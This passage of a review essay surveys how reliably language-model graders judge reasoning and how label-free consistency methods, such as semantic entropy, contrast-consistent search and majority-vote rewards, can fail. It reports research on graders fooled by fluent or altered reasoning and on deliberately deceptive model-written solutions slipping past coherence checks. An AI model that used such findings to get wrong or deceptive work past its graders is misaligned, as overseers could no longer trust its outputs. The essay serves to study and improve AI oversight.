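| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 7.9 → 1.2 |

When they saw only the answers, all four graders did better on DeepSeek's than on Qwen3-8B's. Once the chains were added, a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test this explanation. The effect didn't grow steadily with the ability of the model that wrote the chains. Chains from the two larger Qwen3 models raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate only from 29% to 37% and from 32% to 38%, so something particular to how DeepSeek writes may be partly responsible.

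### Leniency and fluency

A chain can do harm by making a grader worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or by making it more willing to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues measured these effects separately in graders that judged answers about images. Explanations clearly made the graders more lenient but on average had no clear effect on their accuracy in telling right from wrong. When a grader becomes more lenient, a pass is weaker evidence that an answer is right, and a rejection is stronger evidence that it is wrong. With chains, the likelihood ratio of a pass fell slightly, as described earlier. Wrong answers were 1.8 times as likely as right ones to be rejected without chains, and 2.4 times as likely with them.

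The leniency extended to answers that the graders had firmly rejected. When a plausible explanation was added, a grader accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Explanations borrowed from other questions made all 14 graders stricter, so the text had to support the particular answer to sway them, and a longer response alone was not enough.

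Other tests have also found that graders err towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small graders were acceptances of wrong answers. But *Checking the Checkers* also describes a specialised mathematics grader that erred the other way, passing only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of right ones.

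Tu and colleagues also tried to find out which features of a chain graders respond to. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. This interrupted the flow but left the answer and the original reasoning unchanged. When the statements came at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. The statements usually had less effect at the end. Since about 45% of the answers were right, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all the right answers.

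Making one of the statements false, by saying that the Earth takes 100 days to go round the Sun, lowered most graders' pass rates a little further. Adding more falsehoods had no consistent effect. False statements do seem to affect the graders' verdicts, but text that doesn't belong affects them at least as much. It is reasonable to penalize a strange digression, but a grader that relies on text seeming out of place may pass wrong reasoning that reads smoothly.

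When a grader evaluates an agent, it may see the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Even then, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the agent's stated reasoning can make graders mark more failed tasks as successful.

### Broken steps and missing steps

A careful grader should be able to find a visible mistake in a chain of reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this on 450 mathematics solutions whose steps had all been marked correct by human annotators. They replaced one step from the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version written by a model. They then gave graders either the broken step with the steps before it, or the whole chain. They also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

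| Grader | One step: error caught | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: error reported | Whole chain: correct step named | Whole chain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 68% | 40% |

The high detection rates for whole chains are less impressive because the graders also often reported errors in perfect solutions. A verdict of no errors was still good evidence that a chain was intact. The o4-mini grader gave that verdict to 60% of intact chains and 6% of broken ones, a ratio of about ten to one. For GPT-4.1 the ratio was about four to one.

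These ratios are far better than those for DeepSeek's chains in Tu and colleagues' study, probably because the planted errors were easier to see. Mittal and Arike changed one step and left all the later ones unchanged, so the altered step often conflicted with the steps around it. In the parcel chain, this would be like changing the arrival date to 13 March while the next line still said that delivery took 14 days. A grader can catch that without seeing the postmark. The original parcel chain has no such conflict, because the model calculated the duration from the date it had misread.

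Missing steps were harder for graders to judge. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked graders to score its completeness from 0 to 4. When 70% were deleted, the graders' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference score of about 2.2. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the reference scores also came from a model, GPT-4.1, although it could see the full solution and the deleted steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect for all six models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

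A grader can point to a contradiction, but to catch an omission it has to notice that something is missing. The same difference appears when models check legal claims. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), the model GLM-4.7 wrongly reported that a court decision supported a claim in 1.2% of cases where the decision contradicted the claim, and in 9.6% of cases where the decision didn't mention it.

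### Errors that later steps inherit

Process reward models score each step, but it's unclear whether a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake should count as correct. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls such steps "accumulation errors". An example is "Delivery therefore took 10 days" in the parcel chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by scoring the whole chain up to each point, so every score from the first error onward should be "wrong". The grader's task is then to find that first error.

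*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on this task with recent olympiad-level mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier one, and they marked 42% of the steps wrong. The models made the mistakes themselves, so the later steps followed naturally from them.

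Hard2Verify scores graders on a scale where a high mark requires doing well on both correct and flawed solutions, and random guessing would get 50. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3. It had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older, mostly easier benchmark. GPT-5, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a grader, scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify.

Weaker general-purpose graders failed by passing almost everything. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The strict marking rule explains some of this, because it counts a step that follows from a mistake as wrong, while a grader that checks each step only against the earlier ones will pass it. But GPT-4.1 did no better when asked only for the first error, finding it in about 12% of the flawed solutions. It had caught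 83% of Mittal and Arike's planted errors when it judged one step at a time.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for one input, then used it as if it held for all inputs. The human annotators rejected the step, but a fairly strong open grader passed it without mentioning the gap. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) suggests that process reward models may mainly detect text that reads like good reasoning. The two models it examined were rightly unaffected by style changes that preserved the meaning, but each missed logical faults that the other partly detected.

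### When graders explain their verdicts

Many graders explain their verdicts, but an explanation that looks sound does not show that the verdict is correct. Like the reasoning being graded, the explanation comes from a single author and can be coherent but wrong. When o4-mini accepted a broken step in Mittal and Arike's study, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" from what came before. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also describes graders that construct a plausible derivation to support a wrong verdict.

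In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this kind of rationalisation in five small open models. Each grader compared two summaries of a document and explained its choice. In most experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning, so a tie was the sensible verdict. When the summaries had no labels, the graders almost never declared a tie and instead gave reasons for preferring one of two equivalent texts.

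The researchers then labelled each summary as the work of either a language model or an older type of program. They first swapped the labels, then revealed the true ones. After the reveal, the graders changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, although the summaries hadn't changed. Their explanations also changed considerably when the verdict stayed the same. That is weaker evidence of rationalisation, because any change to a model's instructions may alter how it words its explanation.

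The graders did much better when they had to collect their evidence first. They wrote notes on each summary, quoting the passages they relied on, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. They declared a tie in 82–94% of cases and changed their verdicts after the reveal in only 5–22%. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and give no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for larger models or for reasoning chains.

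A grader can reach a correct verdict through unsound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models comparing two responses often picked the right one but gave a flawed critique, at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the same study, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, but they are common on some harder benchmarks.

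### Do stronger graders solve the problem?

Stronger graders make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4.1 at checking olympiad solutions, and giving a grader more time to reason also improved its results. Pandit and colleagues also found that models were usually better at marking the steps of their own solutions than at writing correct ones, so a grader may not need to be as capable as the author of the solution. In Cai and colleagues' study, chains did not raise the false acceptance rates of two of the newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate went from 38% to 36% with chains, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 72% to 66%. But GPT-5.4's rose from 65% to 73%, so not all newer models resist the effect.

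However, the models that write the chains are improving as well. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers. Unlike the graders in Tu and colleagues' study, these wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model that wrote answers had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes weren't simply on harder problems.

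Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Stronger models do this less, and when they make an early mistake, the rest of the solution follows consistently from it. Coherence then loses its value as evidence that a solution is correct.

Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that graders caught. Difficulty mainly made graders reject more right answers. The graders often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and their own solutions were more likely to be wrong on hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of a grader's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, even for the better graders. The graders were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer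 ones may well do better.

Graders still have trouble with unfamiliar material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a grader that has to justify every step of a proof before accepting it. Some flawed proofs still passed because they gave a rigorous form to false mathematics that the model didn't know about. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used purely abstract logic, which doesn't require such knowledge. They found that models often write invalid proof steps that they would reject if they saw the same inference on its own. In such cases the model can spot the error but doesn't do so in context, which better methods of checking might fix.

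Greater ability therefore helps most with errors that the grader could in principle detect from the text and its own knowledge. The grader's reliability depends on its strength relative to the author's, so a grader that is reliable today may become unreliable when a better model writes the reasoning. Even a very capable grader cannot detect errors like the misread postmark unless someone supplies the postmark or a reference answer.

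## Consistency between answers as a test and as a training reward

A grader that reads a single chain of reasoning can't detect that the model misread a date, but it can ask the model more questions and compare the answers, without needing a reference answer. Researchers have used such comparisons to flag unreliable answers, to extract knowledge from a model without labelled examples, and to provide the training reward.

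### Disagreement as a warning sign

The simplest comparison is between repeated answers to one question. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* based on "semantic entropy", which measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, finds the share p of answers in each group, and calculates

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

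If 11 of 16 attempts at the parcel claim give 13 March and five give 17 March, the entropy is 0.90 bits, which is a reason to check the postmark again. If a smudge makes all 16 attempts misread the date as 13 March, the entropy is zero. The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and it misses errors that a model repeats.

Asking related questions can expose some of the repeated errors. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models obey the rule of total probability. In one of the test items, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source may be careful or careless. The records imply a 0.258 probability that one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of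 closure must therefore be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The test compares the model's direct answer about the closure with the probability implied by its other answers. It measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Every item had a known correct answer, so Potash could check whether large gaps went with large errors.

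| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when reworded | Error when gap is 0.1 or less | Error when gap is over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
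| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Every model's direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the gap was large. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is based on only two large gaps, and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 on only four.

Part of this link is arithmetic. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.5, their errors must add up to at least 0.5. But a small gap doesn't guarantee small errors, because both estimates can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. When the gap was tiny, Gemini's direct answers were still off by 0.41 on average. A large gap also doesn't show which estimate to trust. Where the gap was large, the implied figure was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases but 28% of Haiku's.

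Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so averaging wouldn't help. Potash used only the first wording to measure how the gaps relate to error, so it's unclear whether persistent gaps predict error better than unstable ones.

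### Consistency without commitment

A model can also pass a consistency test by never committing itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small open models a set of premises and asked two questions: whether a claim follows from them, and whether its negation does. A common way to score the answers is

violation = max(0, p(claim) + p(negation) − 1)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to "yes". A model that gives 5% to both gets a perfect score of zero, as does any model whose two probabilities add up to 1 or less. Mohammad and Hasan call this vacuous coherence.

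Of the four models in the main test, Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest average violation, 0.025, but it took a side on only 7.4% of the 204 examples. At the other extreme, TinyLlama took a side on 79% of them and contradicted itself to some degree on every one.

Giving low probabilities to both a claim and its negation is sometimes right, since the premises may settle neither. But Qwen2.5-3B declined to take a side more than 90% of the time whether the correct label was "true", "false" or "uncertain". The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B took a side four times as often and was slightly more accurate overall (40% against 38%). Mohammad and Hasan warn that a training reward could teach models to hedge if it penalises contradictions but not declining to take a side, though they didn't train any models to test this.

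If the questions are about whether the claim is true, rather than whether it follows from some premises, a stricter test can require the two probabilities to add up to exactly 1. A model could still pass by answering 50% to everything.

### Searching inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to rule out the 50% answer when they tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. They wanted a method that would work even when the model's output is false, for example because it is imitating human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

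1. Write out each yes-no question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Feed both texts to the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself is less of a clue.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. The model itself doesn't change.

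Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Training adjusts it to minimise this quantity, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives both texts 50% has a loss of 0 + 0.25, and one that gives both 0% has a loss of 1 + 0. The loss is zero only when the probe gives one text 100% and the other 0%.

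Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. The probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80% to 71%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

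A probe that classifies every true statement as false and every false statement as true also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever of the two ways of reading the probe's output was more accurate. Choosing between them requires some correct labels, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much broader, and their theorem is a version of the alternative systems objection. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if it contains the letter k and 0 if not. For a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, and all of them get a perfect score.

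The theorem doesn't show that training will find one of these rules, since a simple probe can't express most of them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each text included the line "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A standard technique that looks only for the largest variation in the activations gave similar results. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be the truth.

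Consistency can still expose a probe that has learned the wrong thing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that other researchers trained on labelled sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. They argue that neither accuracy on a test set nor consistency is enough to identify a model's beliefs. For example, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" are both consistent ways of sorting sentences, and they largely agree on the well-known facts that researchers use as tests.

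### Labels that predict one another

The method of Wen and colleagues, called internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that predict one another as well as obeying simple logical rules. The score for a set of labels is

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, though less often as the search goes on.

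Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. Two make opposite claims about whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and two make opposite claims about whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Logic requires only that each pair contain one true statement. Under the pretrained model's probabilities, a set of true/false labels that favors honesty will probably favor correct code too, and this set is more likely than the opposite one, which favors lying and cheating. Contrast-consistent search has no comparable basis for choosing between a set of labels and its opposite.

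The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on different labels. In the last row, "correct labels" means ordinary human ratings, because the dataset has no better labels.

| Task | Labels from the model itself | Correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
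| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right only 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, again close to the result with correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another model scored it the same on average as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

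These results show that the most coherent set of labels can be close to the truth on questions a model already understands. The misconceptions task is especially good evidence, because popular errors also fit together and appear often in the text that models learn from. But when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing at which poems they preferred, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Without the rule against contradictions, the search also nearly always gave every example in the helpfulness task the same label, since identical labels are very easy to predict from one another.

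Another test by Wen and colleagues suggests that the remaining errors aren't random. They added random mistakes to a set of correct labels until it matched the accuracy of the model's own set. Models did worse with these labels than with their own. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. If so, the mistakes fit that understanding too, and a further search for coherence would be unlikely to find them.

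*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is often the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of these properties. No method they tested did reliably well on any of them, including methods that train on easy labelled questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones. Combining methods only partly helped.

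### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards each of a model's attempts at an unlabelled question for matching the most common answer (the majority vote).

Rewarding a model for consistent answers can make it more accurate. A model that gets a question right on 60% of attempts can learn to get it right every time, and what it learns from one question can help it answer others. *TTRL* found that the trained model can beat the original model's majority vote and comes close to a model trained on the correct answers.

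A wrong majority label does less harm when the other wrong answers are scattered. Suppose five of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and nine give nine other wrong answers. Those nine correctly get no reward, so nine of the 16 rewards are still correct. In the parcel case, 11 attempts give the wrong date, 13 March, and five give the right one, 17 March, so all 16 rewards are wrong.

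Over several rounds of training, the model then gives the wrong answer more and more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a "false-popular" answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows. The loss isn't limited to the questions the model gets wrong. As an invented example, take 100 questions:

| | Right answer's share of attempts | Most common answer's share |
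|---|---|---|
| 70 questions, before training | 80% | 80% (right) |
| 30 questions, before training | 30% | 50% (wrong) |
| 70 questions, after training | 100% | 100% (right) |
| 30 questions, after training | 0% | 100% (wrong) |

Using consistency as a training reward can destroy its value as a test. If training takes each question all the way to its majority answer and has no other effect, average accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. Before training, a grader could have used the split votes to flag the 30 questions that the majority got wrong. After training, the votes on all 100 questions are unanimous, so semantic entropy is zero everywhere and can no longer help a grader find those errors.

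*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of majority voting into two parts. One is sampling error, since a small number of attempts may by chance produce a different winner than the long-run one. The other is bias, where the long-run winner is wrong. The table shows how often the majority is wrong in a simple case with two possible answers.

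| Attempts that are right, in the long run | Majority wrong, 15 attempts | Majority wrong, 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 2% |
| 40% | 79% | 98% |

More attempts nearly eliminate the sampling error in the first row, but in the second they make the wrong result nearly certain. You can't tell from the votes which row a question belongs to, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the 60 are right or wrong. Wang and colleagues state that the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so they try to limit only the damage from sampling, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is unreliable. Their method matched or beat the best existing version of majority-vote training in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

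Other researchers have tried to use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that keeping only the winning answer discards information about how the other answers were distributed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. Both changes should help when a wrong answer wins narrowly, but neither can help when a smudged postmark leads to a unanimous vote for the wrong date.

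### When optimizing coherence should work

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why label-free methods often succeed. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its log-probability under a model, adding the answers one at a time:

coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The negative of this number is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model. Answers that follow a pattern the model has learned need few bits.

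In one of their examples, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. It gives 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips. Taken alone, mustard is the likelier burger sauce (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is the likelier choice for chips by the same margin. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers and the most likely to be entirely right. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, mustard and ketchup would get more individual answers right on average, 0.7 out of two compared with 0.6. So even with a perfect model, the most coherent set of answers isn't always the most accurate one.

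The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues concerns learning from N labelled examples together with many unlabelled questions. The learner looks for answers that match the labels and are also coherent. A simpler result on the way to the theorem shows what coherence contributes. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2 × (bits needed to describe the true answers) + log₂ e

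Suppose there are 10,000 labelled examples and δ is 0.05. If the model needs 50 bits to describe the true answers, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 85%. At 500 bits, the guarantee falls to 55%. At 5,000 bits, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Under the full theorem, the best guarantee comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process.

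Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee, and that the method with the best guarantee may not be the most accurate in practice. The theorem also relies on labelled examples, while majority voting and the method of Wen and colleagues use none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining already supplies the equivalent of labels, but they give only a heuristic argument for this, not a proof.

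The experiments by Qiu and colleagues fit the theory but don't test it very hard. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics questions, using its own answers to other questions as examples. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best of four settings. On questions it hadn't used in this way, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but picking that round requires the correct answers, and accuracy had usually fallen again by the end. In early trials, some runs also collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. The researchers made this rarer by generating half of the new answers without the latest examples. The model's developer reports 44.4% accuracy on the same benchmark, so the procedure may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had.

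In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to mathematics problems. A tiny model judged them in groups of about five on related topics. It found the deceptive solutions more probable when it judged each one separately. Qiu and colleagues then used the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio to measure how much more probable the solutions were together than they would be if unrelated. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a liar must avoid truths that would expose the lie, so the lie fits less well with related material. That is a good reason to compare answers across questions, but they go too far in claiming that making answers plausible across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". A model that has misread a date can answer every related question consistently with that mistake. GPT-5 was also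 following an instruction to deceive, and a model trained to pass the test might write deceptive answers that fit together better.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method would favour any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods improbable from the start, because they conflict with much of what the model has read. This is plausible for conspiracy theories about well-documented events. But they also say that the guarantee no longer holds when the new questions are unrelated to the earlier training.

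The theory works only if the pretrained model is already somewhat reliable, much as Lewis requires witnesses to have some credibility before they agree. Models learn from a great deal of text by people who were reporting facts, so on many topics their answers are much better than guesses, and searching for answers that fit together can amplify this advantage. But for the search to end at the truth, the model must find the true answers more probable than any rival set, not just more probable than chance. Suppose a model choosing among ten dates gives the right one on 30% of its attempts and a particular wrong one on 50%. The right date comes up three times as often as it would by chance, but the wrong one wins nearly every vote taken over many attempts. Lewis's witnesses avoid this problem because they are independent and so have no shared error to agree on, whereas repeated attempts by one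 model often share errors.

### Do language models track only coherence?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models can't meet any condition of this kind. In their view, a model learns only which words tend to go together, so it produces coherent text whether or not it is true, and fills gaps in its training data with plausible fiction. They conclude that better rewards can't stop models from making things up, and that only a separate system with access to facts can.

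Their main evidence comes from their own earlier study, in which an external program checked a model's answers against structured data about American rivers and about philosophers, and blocked any answer it couldn't confirm. No false answers got through. This shows that an outside check can work very well where someone has compiled the facts, but it doesn't show that the model had no information about the truth, because the program would block false answers from any source, however knowledgeable.

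The rest of the case depends on what models are trained to do. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this kind of argument, because a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people often have true beliefs because such beliefs helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, a system that represents facts about the world can more easily predict the next word of an encyclopedia. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that the training objective can't rule out such representations, not that models definitely have them.

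The experiments also count against the strong form of the claim, that coherence in a language model has no connection with truth, because labels chosen only for fitting together led to 91% accuracy at spotting misconceptions. Potash built the test items from invented names and records, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, yet inconsistencies still helped to identify the less accurate models. This counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's further claim that a model's uncertainty reflects only how common a pattern is in its training text, and not whether the model knows the answer.

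Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case about facts that the training text doesn't establish. A model can learn from pretraining how refund rules usually work and how to count the days between two dates, but not when a particular parcel arrived.

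## Panels of graders and debates between models

Agreement among Lewis's witnesses could make a claim nearly certain because their mistakes were independent. A single grader reading a single chain can't provide that kind of evidence. One possible remedy is to have several graders, ideally from different companies, vote on the chain. Another is to have one model argue against the chain and a judge decide which side is right.

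### How many graders a panel is worth

Give each of n graders an error score of 1 when its verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let v be the variance of each score, and let r be the correlation between any two graders' scores. This is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The average of the n scores then has a variance of

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent graders' scores would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

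effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation of errors | 3 graders | 10 graders | 100 graders | Most that any panel can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number measures how steady the panel's average is, which is slightly different from how strongly a unanimous verdict supports an answer. Suppose each of ten graders passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the graders were independent, ten passes would have a ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Now suppose that on a random half of the answers, all ten give the same verdict because they react to the same feature of the chain, and that they judge the other half independently. The correlation between any two graders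 is then 0.5. All ten pass 62% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, so their unanimous approval has a ratio of only 4.2.

### Measuring shared errors

Graders can share errors because they learned from much of the same text, including the same popular mistakes. Companies also train models in similar ways, which could lead them all to overrate orderly, confident prose. And the graders on a panel usually read the same chain of reasoning. Ten graders who read "13 March" in the parcel chain are all relying on a single reading of the postmark, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date.

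*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

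Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that graders favour models similar to themselves. Their measure of similarity is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

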